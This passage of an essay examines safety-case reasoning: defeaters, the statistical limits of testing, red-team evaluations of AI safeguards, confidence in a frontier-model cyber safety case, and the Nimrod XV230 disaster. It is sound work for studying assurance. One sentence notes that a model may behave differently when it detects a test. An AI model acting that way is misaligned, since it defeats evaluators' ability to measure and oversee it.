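In the release case, the 300 attempts per attacker are an undercutting defeater, because the testers' results are about single attempts and the safeguards claim is about whole campaigns. The developer could run longer tests or change the system. If it closed an account after three blocked requests, even an attacker with a 1 in 2,000 chance per attempt would have an overall chance of only about 0.15%. But the attacker might open new accounts, which is another defeater the developer would have to address. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a separate team to build a case for the opposite conclusion, which may succeed with a single strong defeater.

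This search could go on for ever. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for stopping is indefeasibility, a term from the theory of knowledge. A case meets this standard when its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always remain. Its authors may accept a doubt if they have examined it and consciously decided that it is small enough.

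Nobody can tell whether a case literally meets this standard, because there may be a serious doubt that nobody has thought of. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a search for doubts that is thorough enough to persuade the people with a stake in the result. That is reasonable, but those people then have to judge when the search is thorough enough, and the public may want it to continue longer than the developer does.

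### Two conditions for a sound case

Bloomfield and Rushby describe their approach as a form of Natural Language Deductivism, a view they take from the philosopher Leo Groarke. It treats an argument in ordinary language as an approximation to a valid proof whose premises are reasonable or plausible instead of certain. Rushby's conditions for a sound case make this more exact:

1. Every reasoning step is deductively valid.
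2. The evidence in every evidential step passes the threshold for accepting its claim.

"Sound" has a weaker meaning here than in logic, where a sound argument has true premises. A case can pass both tests and still have a false conclusion, because evidence that meets a threshold may be misleading.

Rushby doesn't say when assessors should set the thresholds, but Schauer's defence of rules suggests setting them before seeing the evidence. If the developer's assessors set the threshold at 0.2 after learning that the test results score 0.24, the second condition no longer constrains them.

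### Can every reasoning step be valid?

The engineers who developed structured safety cases accepted that the arguments would be inductive and would not amount to proofs, because they knew that nobody could test every path through a large program or foresee every event around a plant.

Hempel raised a problem that gives this view a deeper basis. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless something rigid encloses it, somebody is hammering one end flat, or some other exception applies. If nobody can list every exception, nobody can state the law in a form that guarantees its predictions. Other philosophers, including Hempel's student Frederick Suppe, rejected his account of the problem. But safety engineers face a similar problem, since any list of the conditions under which a system is safe may leave one out. One could conclude that their reasoning steps are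 always inductive.

Rushby replies that engineers would gain nothing by saying so. He argues that if an inductive step is any good, some missing premise would make it valid. Responsible engineers would leave that premise out only if they knew nothing about it, and then they couldn't estimate how much doubt it causes.

That last inference is hasty. If one in 20 past searches for hazards had missed a serious one, the developer would have some idea of how much to doubt its own search, even though it couldn't name what it may have missed. Rushby could use the same record as evidence about the other-routes claim. Either way, the developer would be equally unsure whether the model is safe enough.

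Others treat safety arguments as defeasible, meaning that a conclusion stands until somebody produces a good reason against it. Logicians have developed systems for drawing provisional conclusions from conflicting information. Rushby thinks these suit a robot whose cameras give conflicting readings, or an emergency doctor who must treat a patient before all the test results arrive. A developer writing a safety case usually has time to resolve a conflict, and he thinks the developer should do so before drawing any conclusion. This is convincing for the period before release. After release, users may report new ways past the safeguards every week, and the developer then has to act before all the evidence is in, much as the doctor does.

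John Goodenough and colleagues propose that confidence in a safety case should come mainly from eliminating defeaters, which are reasons for doubting it. They revive Francis Bacon's idea that a theory becomes more credible as such reasons are ruled out, and they suggest measuring confidence roughly by the share of identified defeaters that have been eliminated. Rushby objects that anyone can raise this share by listing many similar defeaters that are easy to answer. He also thinks that people need a positive argument for how a system stays safe before they can find the most damaging objections to it.

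### What the valid form gains

Making a step valid does not reduce the total doubt. A developer that is unsure whether it has found every route to a catastrophe can make the calculation valid by adding the other-routes claim, but it will be just as unsure of the result. Govier made a similar complaint about premises that merely repeat an inference.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a premise of this kind while a case is incomplete. An engineer who can't yet justify a step may add the side-claim "something missing here" without evidence. This makes the step formally valid, and the unsupported claim marks unfinished work. It does no harm as long as nobody mistakes it for a finished premise.

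The other-routes claim is more useful because people can investigate it separately. Engineers can search for hazards, and an outside expert can name a route that they missed or argue that its chance is above 2 in 100 million. So the valid form is more useful when the added premise can have its own evidence. It also lets reviewers check one step at a time, since a valid step remains valid whatever happens elsewhere in the case. Rushby also hopes for a psychological benefit, because an engineer who claims that a conclusion follows is telling reviewers "this is where we make our stand", and they know what to attack.

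One drawback is that claims strong enough to entail the conclusion may be harder to support. The developer might have good evidence that attackers rarely succeed but little evidence that their chance of success is below 1 in 500. Rushby answers that if engineers can't find claims that both entail the conclusion and have good evidence, they should change the design. For the developer, that might mean improving the safeguards or releasing only to vetted customers.

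In 2015 Rushby called his proposal radical and said it remained to be seen whether it was feasible. He expected it to work better for claims that software meets its requirements than for claims that a whole system is safe. *Assurance 2.0* still allows inductive steps where engineers can't avoid them, provided they acknowledge the gap.

### Where value judgements enter

Defining "safe enough" requires the first value judgement. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases about systems with machine learning, note that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is usually too vague for evidence to support directly. CAE therefore includes a type of step called concretion, in which engineers replace a vague term with a more precise one. In the invented case, the developer used this step to choose the figures of 1,000 deaths and one in ten million. A director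 who thinks an event with 100 deaths should also count can accept all the evidence and calculations and still reject the top-level claim.

Thresholds for evidence involve value judgements too. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidelines for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, but only 26 for software at a much lower level of risk. Rushby accepts lower thresholds for less dangerous systems because the reasoning steps remain valid. This practice fits Rudner's argument that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rushby also leaves open whether assessors should try above all to avoid accepting false claims, even if they reject more true ones, as criminal courts try to avoid convicting the innocent. Assessors face the same choice when they decide whether a residual doubt is small enough to accept.

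The last step is from the top-level claim to permission to deploy. Rushby notes that regulators in most industries decide on deployment using an estimate of how likely the system is to fail. Confidence in a safety case is a different quantity because it concerns the argument rather than the system. A board therefore needs a decision rule that covers both, such as "a developer may release a model if it has a sound case that the risk is below the ceiling". If the board accepts that rule and the case meets Rushby's two conditions, permission follows.

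They may have reasons to want a stricter rule. Murugesan and colleagues point out that the case for letting Tim drive Jon to the game leaves out the condition of Tim's car. Faulty brakes would not make Tim a worse driver, but Jon's father would be right to say no because of them, even if the claim that Tim is a safe driver were true and well supported.

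## How much confidence tests and arguments can give, 1993 to 2026

According to Rushby, a safety case is sound only if the evidence for each claim passes a threshold. Tests alone may never supply enough evidence for a claim that a failure is extremely rare. Two papers argued this about software in 1993, when manufacturers were already using computers to control airliners.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

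The aviation limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying. It is difficult, however, to show that a system meets the limit.

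In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could still expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

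Testers could instead run the system for a shorter time and hope to see no failures. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from such a run. If failures occur at a constant average rate, then after t hours without one, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). So after 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance that the software will fail within the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

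An engineer can gain more confidence by starting with a favourable opinion of the system, but then most of the final confidence comes from that opinion. In one example, an engineer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only 1,000 hours. She essentially has to believe before testing that the system will last the million hours.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

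A good record with earlier products adds only a little confidence. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nobody had any prior view of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten straight successes, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%.

The most promising use of prior confidence is a formula in Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance*. The chance that a system runs for a long period without failure is the chance that it has no faults, plus the chance that it has faults but they cause no failure in that time. If engineers are 90% sure that the software has no faults, the chance of running without failure is at least 90%, however long the period. But about one in ten aircraft types with that level of confidence would have faults, so Rushby looks to earlier failure-free operation for evidence that those faults rarely cause failures. The 90% comes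 mostly from the argument about how engineers designed and checked the software.

Regulators have responded in different ways. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s never let operators assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so an operator who needed a lower failure rate had to add a separate safety mechanism. Civil aviation authorities instead asked for good development practice and set no numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought such practice gave far less assurance than was needed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international standard of 2010 still recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

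### What a clean result establishes

Most claims about AI models concern less extreme rates, and for these a run of tests with no failures can establish something definite. Suppose testers make n independent trials, each with the same chance p of a failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

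- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

If the true rate were above 3/n, testers would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. (This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n. To say that, we would also need a view of how likely different rates were before the tests.)

In the invented release decision, 1,000 failed attempts give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The developer's safety case claims that each attacker has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting help. But if each attempt had a 0.3% chance, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. To bring the bound for the whole campaign down to 1 in 500, the testers would need a bound of about 1 in 150,000 per attempt, which would take about 450,000 attempts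 without a success.

Even that assumes that future use will resemble the tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that without an assumption linking test requests to real ones, finding no failures in testing sets no upper limit on harm in use. (A red team is a group of testers who try to make a model misbehave.) Suppose a model gives harmful answers to only one type of request, which the testers almost never made but users make constantly. The testers may see no failures even though most real requests lead to harm.

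Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to those questions. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the questions came from ordinary users and the test prompts imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

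The trials must also be independent. If the 1,000 attempts were 40 requests reworded 25 times each, a failure on one wording would make failures on the others more likely. Even if the correlation between wordings is only 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 1,000 attempts are then equivalent to about 294 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1%. The effective number of trials falls much further if testers adapt each attempt to the last reply. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, so ten experts who make 100 attempts each have run ten trials. If all ten fail, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is about 26%.

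### From a loss ratio to a number of tests

Kaur uses the same principle as the expected-utility threshold derived earlier to determine when a clean result is good enough for a board to release a model. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. The board should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If those odds are O before testing, a clean result has to multiply them by 1/(L × O) or less. With L = 100 and even odds (O = 1), that factor is 0.01.

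How far each clean trial moves the odds depends on what "unsafe" and "safe" mean. Kaur compares a harm rate of p with a safe rate of p/2, since developers most often claim to have cut harm by half. If p is 1 in 100, the calculation runs:

- **Chance of a clean trial if the model is unsafe:** 0.99
- **Chance of a clean trial if it is safe:** 0.995
- **Effect of each clean trial on the odds:** 0.99 / 0.995 = 0.994975
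- **Clean trials needed:** ln 0.01 / ln 0.994975 = 914.1, so 915

| Unsafe harm rate | Safe harm rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for only the top row. Kaur means this to defend such suites as well as criticise them, because critics have begun to dismiss them altogether. When harm is fairly common, its absence from a test is strong evidence of safety. At a rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence of safety than one harmful answer would be of danger, but at 1 in 1,000 the harmful answer would be stronger evidence.

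The figures in the table follow from their premises, but a board has a lot of choice in setting those premises. A board that uses the top row counts a model as safe even if it gives a harmful answer once in 200 attempts. If the board counted a model as safe only if it never gave a harmful answer, 459 clean trials would be enough. If it set the safe rate at nine-tenths of the unsafe rate, it would need 4,562. The model's true rate may also lie between the safe and unsafe rates, in which case neither description fits.

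Prior odds matter just as much. Directors who start by thinking the model is ten times as likely to be unsafe as safe need 1,372 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100, while those who start with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of safety need none, because they already meet the release condition. Kaur wants developers to publish the loss ratio and the prior odds with each result, so that outsiders can at least see how much of the conclusion the directors had assumed.

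Larger test suites won't help with the rarest harms. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent trials. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result from that many trials can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe. Nobody has good measurements of how often models would help with catastrophic weapons, so it isn't clear which harms fall below this rate. For those that do, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging their test suites and rely on other evidence.

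Better tests can give confidence that more tests can't. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative figures, that a skilled team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Three independent failures multiply them by 1/729, a larger reduction than the board needs when L is 100 and the odds start even. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, one failure multiplies the odds by only two thirds, and the board would need 12 independent failures.

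To learn how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, the team has to try it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models for comparison, but Kaur found that they almost never report the success rate. Even a reported rate may mislead, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### How doubt accumulates in an argument

Test results support only some of the claims in a safety case, and the top-level claim usually needs several claims to be true together. Suppose an argument has ten necessary sub-claims and the assessors are 99% sure of each. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the ten separate 1% chances, or 10%. So the assessors can be at least 90% sure that all ten are true, but they can't justify a higher minimum without further information.

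Assuming the sub-claims are independent barely changes this result, since 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times is 90.4%. The figure would reach 99% only if the same circumstances made all ten false together. With 100 sub-claims at 99% each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the assessors can't guarantee any confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby take their standard from Natural Language Deductivism, which requires a valid argument with plausible premises. An argument can meet this standard and still have a conclusion that is much less plausible than any of its premises.

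The safety case for the invented release rests on four claims, about attackers, safeguards, capability and other routes. If the assessors are 95% sure of each, they can be at least 80% sure that all four are true. The top-level claim may be more likely than that, because it could still be true if one of the four were false. For example, more people might try to misuse the model than the developer expects, but the safeguards might also be better than the developer claims.

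A remaining doubt of 20% would still be serious. Suppose that, if the argument is wrong, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. The doubt adds 0.2 × 1/100,000, or 2 in a million, to the overall chance. That is 20 times the board's ceiling, even though the conclusion of the safety case is that the model is below it. To bring this contribution under the ceiling, the assessors would need to cut their doubt to less than 1%. The confidence a board needs therefore depends on how bad things could be if the argument is wrong, much as Rudner said of scientific hypotheses.

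Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences where claims are independent and adding doubts where they may not be. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either calculation for general use. They object that confidence in the top-level claim always comes out very low, whatever the structure of the argument. Sub-claims may cover different circumstances or support the same point in different ways, and in the second case combining them should raise confidence.

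### Independent lines of argument and shared assumptions

Suppose a developer has two arguments that its safeguards work, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But suppose both rely on the same guide for deciding which answers count as harmful, and there is a 2% chance that the guide misses answers that would help an attacker, in which case both arguments fail. Even if the remaining errors are independent, the chance that both arguments are wrong is now about 2.1%, more than eight times as high. Adding a third argument that used the same guide would only reduce the chance that all three are wrong to about 2.0%.

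Software engineers met this problem when they tried to avoid the limits of testing. They had several teams write the same program separately and used the majority output, so that a mistake in one version would not matter. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they aren't, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

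John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, another team's is more likely to fail on it too. This can happen even if the teams never speak to each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still report clear evidence, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that separate versions bring some gain over a single one.

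A long test also cannot establish that the versions fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the voting system would fail about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose the versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing, and might then claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

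The same caution applies to the hired testers in the release decision. Two teams that learned from the same published attacks may both miss the method a real attacker finds, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Do methods for measuring confidence work?

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). Five of the twelve used Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, which treat disbelief and lack of evidence separately. One used a weighted average.

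Most of the proposals came with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway point out that one such answer can't show that a method is reliable, though a single bad answer is a reason to doubt it. So they tried to reproduce each example and then looked for a case, where possible a variant of the original, in which the method gave an implausible result. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals. Bloomfield and Rushby overstate this in *Assurance 2.0*, where they write that all twelve had failed. This doesn't mean the other three passed, since Graydon and Holloway had not reproduced an example for two of them. Only two of the twelve proposals had any empirical assessment.

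Such a method can give too much confidence. Denney, Pai and Habli propose calculating confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in the proof that the software meets it. Suppose the two have equal weight, the proof is flawless and the specification is certainly wrong. The average is 50%, but confidence should be close to zero, because the proof shows only that the software will reliably do the wrong thing.

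Graydon and Holloway accept that a method with a counterexample might still do better on average than people judging without a method, but they say that showing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies. Until someone does such studies, they would not recommend using any of these methods to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. They also worry that decision-makers may trust nonsense because a calculated figure looks rigorous.

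Bloomfield and Rushby give examples for and against expressing confidence in numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby now use numbers only after checking an argument's logic and searching for defeaters. They say their new method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That is an advantage over the earlier proposals, but it doesn't provide the experimental evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

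### Confidence in a safety case for a frontier model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure confidence in an argument about a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. They applied the *Assurance 2.0* approach to part of a published safety case template. The template's top-level claim is that deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and the supporting argument is that the model lacks the ability to help attackers.

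They compare confidence in such a claim to trust in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, we can be 95% confident in the next one. Nobody has a comparable record for safety cases about frontier models, so the probabilities have to come from judgement. Barrett and colleagues wanted judgements that outsiders could reproduce, so they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after considering each other's reasons. They used language models in place of the experts.

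This makes the estimates easier to repeat and inspect. But a procedure can give the same wrong answer every time, and language models trained on similar text may share mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Barrett and colleagues claim only that the approach deserves further investigation.

They then combined probabilities for a small fragment of the argument that had seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied confidences or added doubts. They suspect that such high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about future events, and harder still for a complete safety case. Their calculation treats every component as necessary and independent. They note that the requirement might be less strict if several different arguments supported the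 same claim.

A developer could also make a more modest claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast "the system poses no cyber risk" with a claim that the chance of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. The developer may be much more confident in the second claim, but must then persuade the board or a regulator to accept that chance of harm. Making the second claim turns some of the doubt about the argument into a risk that people can compare with an acceptability criterion.

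Barrett and colleagues still recommend assessing confidence systematically, because the attempt exposes weak points and leads to better safety cases even when the final number isn't credible. They propose that developers prioritize defeaters by how likely each is to prove justified, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. They also call for common guidelines, since frontier model developers have no equivalent of the aircraft software guidelines DO-178C and have to decide for themselves when they have done enough. Because developers have blind spots about their own systems, Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to examine each safety case specifically to find flaws.

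## Safety cases that failed, and the criticism that followed, from 2006

Outside reviewers can find flaws that a developer has missed, but only if they read the safety case. The British Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser for the safety case of the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, but the adviser approved the manufacturer's work without reading any of its reports. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in flight because of a hazard that the manufacturer had listed, and all 14 people on board died.

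### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes what followed. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. The cabin lost pressure within a minute. The crew turned towards Kandahar and sent a distress call, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning. Soon afterwards, a pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

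The fire began in a bay beside a fuel tank. A duct there carried hot air from one engine to another, so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the duct ran through the bottom of the bay, where leaking fuel could collect, and close to fuel pipes with many couplings. Engineers had introduced design flaws when they fitted the duct in about 1969, a cooling unit in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire extinguisher.

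The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes. It published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

### How three organisations approved the case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, including the Nimrod, which had already been in service for more than 30 years. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took four years and cost about £400,000.

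Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In his executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he says that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was left both "Open" and "Unclassified".

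At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team had not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ had not read them at all, but both signed the work off. The project team later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated hazard H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader, Baber, said afterwards that they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". He thought a higher grade would have been right and would have led to further action.

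BAE Systems (2009) responded that it had learnt from its mistakes and had already made improvements. Haddon-Cave also blamed pressure on the ministry, where the organisation responsible for maintaining military equipment had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. *XV230 Chapter 13*, part of his report, quotes a 1998 warning about the conflict between "ever-reducing resources" and increasing demands on the Nimrod fleet.

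### The step that failed

The argument for the Nimrod can be set out roughly like this:

- **Completeness claim:** the engineers have identified every hazard that could destroy the aircraft.
- **Hazards claim:** the risk from each of these hazards is tolerable.
- **Rule:** an aircraft is acceptably safe if the risk from every such hazard is tolerable.
- **Conclusion:** the Nimrod is acceptably safe.

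The argument is valid, although the rule is questionable because many tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one. At the handover in 2004, the hazards claim lacked adequate support for the 40% of hazards that were still open. Writing the argument in valid form would have exposed this, because the engineers would have needed a separate claim about H73 and would have had to give evidence for it or mark it as unfinished. But the labels "Open" and "Unclassified" already served much the same purpose, and they didn't help people who hadn't read the reports.

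Once the project team had rated H73 "Tolerable", the assessment of the hazard was complete on paper and the argument was logically valid. The remaining fault was in the evidence, because the team had no good grounds for the rating. A check for validity could have stopped the safety case in 2004, while it was still unfinished, but would have passed it once the rating was added.

The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" rested on a poor inductive argument. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free operation, 30 years without such a fire would give only an even chance of another 30, assuming that nothing about the fleet had changed and nobody had a prior opinion of it. But much had changed. The aircraft were ageing, the air force had been flying them more intensively since the late 1990s, and they had flown their first 20 years without the permanent refuelling equipment. There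 had also been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was complete.

The Nimrod was already in service, so nobody needed a convincing safety case to begin flying it. The people responsible for it assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork, whereas Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

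Even after the accident, officials disagreed about whether the remaining Nimrods could fly. A coroner recommended grounding them until engineers had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood ALARP, and he saw no need for an urgent warning about the fleet. They also disagreed about where the fuel had come from, so their dispute was about both the facts and the criterion for acceptable risk.

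### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he told the nuclear industry that such documents had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Many were very long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described old aircraft as originally designed. The ministry often paid consultants who had never seen the aircraft to write the safety cases. Very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the Nimrod safety case existed, though the crews and mechanics there knew most about how the aircraft behaved. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the same problem as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so.

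Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms after Piper Alpha, had already heard similar complaints when he led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses told him that auditors examined paperwork without checking what happened on the railway, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Structured diagrams don't prevent this. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and he warned that complexity can give false comfort. He also objected to putting "the system is safe" at the top of a diagram, because the writers then look for ways to reach that conclusion. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, who helped develop structured safety cases, suggested to him that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed. For the Nimrod, that would have drawn attention to the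 open hazards.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the ministry keep them, rename them "Risk Cases", and make them much shorter. He also wanted the ministry's own staff to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009). Having insiders write the case should improve its content, but it makes independent review more important. This makes his proposal that the regulator own each case harder to defend, because the regulator would then be judging its own work.

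The dispute over lifting reactor fuel, described in Fingleton's 2025 review of nuclear regulation, wasted effort in a different way. The reactor's designers had to keep defending an arrangement that the regulator eventually accepted, whereas the Nimrod's paperwork left a serious hazard in place. In both cases, more argument did not lead to a better understanding of the machine.

### Fallacies in published safety cases

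Accident inquiries examine only the safety cases of systems that have failed. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) looked at safety cases not linked to an accident, to find out whether bad reasoning extends beyond failed systems. The researchers found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of them read each argument separately, noted any reasoning they thought faulty, and agreed on a final list.

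| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic control across Europe | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(Reviewer A first noted three fallacies in the Swiss case, but both reviewers later agreed that one of them was sound reasoning.)

In the first case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were repetitions of one inference, and counting that inference once would cut the total to 15. The two air traffic cases were preliminary. The study judged the arguments but not the safety of the systems.

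Some of the mistakes were still serious. The first case gave four reasons for believing that a pilot training programme was well designed, but three of them were only that somebody had specified parts of it. The argument in the third case was that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be. It left out handovers, when a controller in one region passes an aircraft to a controller in the next. To make the inference valid, the writers would have had to add a side-claim that handovers are safe, which would have exposed the omission.

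Greenwell and colleagues used these results to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed safety arguments don't contain it, and wishful thinking because writers are unlikely to state it openly. Three years later, Haddon-Cave reported a deliberate failure to disclose open hazards and a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe. A reviewer who looks only for fallacies in the text could miss such problems.

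*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader checklist. Gohar and colleagues searched 20 years of research and found only six usable safety arguments with recorded defeaters. They sorted the defeaters into seven groups, only one of which is logical fallacies. Others include changes in the operating environment, weak evidence and sabotage. A claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for a flight fails if the battery monitor is badly calibrated, even if the logic is sound. The sample is small, and nobody has yet tested whether the list helps reviewers. Gohar and colleagues also warn that fixed categories might discourage people from thinking of new problems.

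### Does arguing for safety encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and thinks this goal invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence for what one already believes. She proposes that engineers instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

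Leveson (2014) developed the point on an engineers' mailing list, writing that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias because engineers have to follow it and don't select what to show the regulator. Andrew Rae, another participant, summarised her further worry that regulators who read an argument for safety adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it and stop acting as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked why, if the bias is so serious, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf. His question assumes that it doesn't, which also needs evidence.

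The Nimrod case supports Leveson's diagnosis, since the people involved believed the aircraft was safe before they started. It gives less support to her remedy. Engineers had looked for hazards and listed the one that mattered, but the project team judged it tolerable. A required process can stop people from leaving out a topic, but bias can still affect how they judge what they find.

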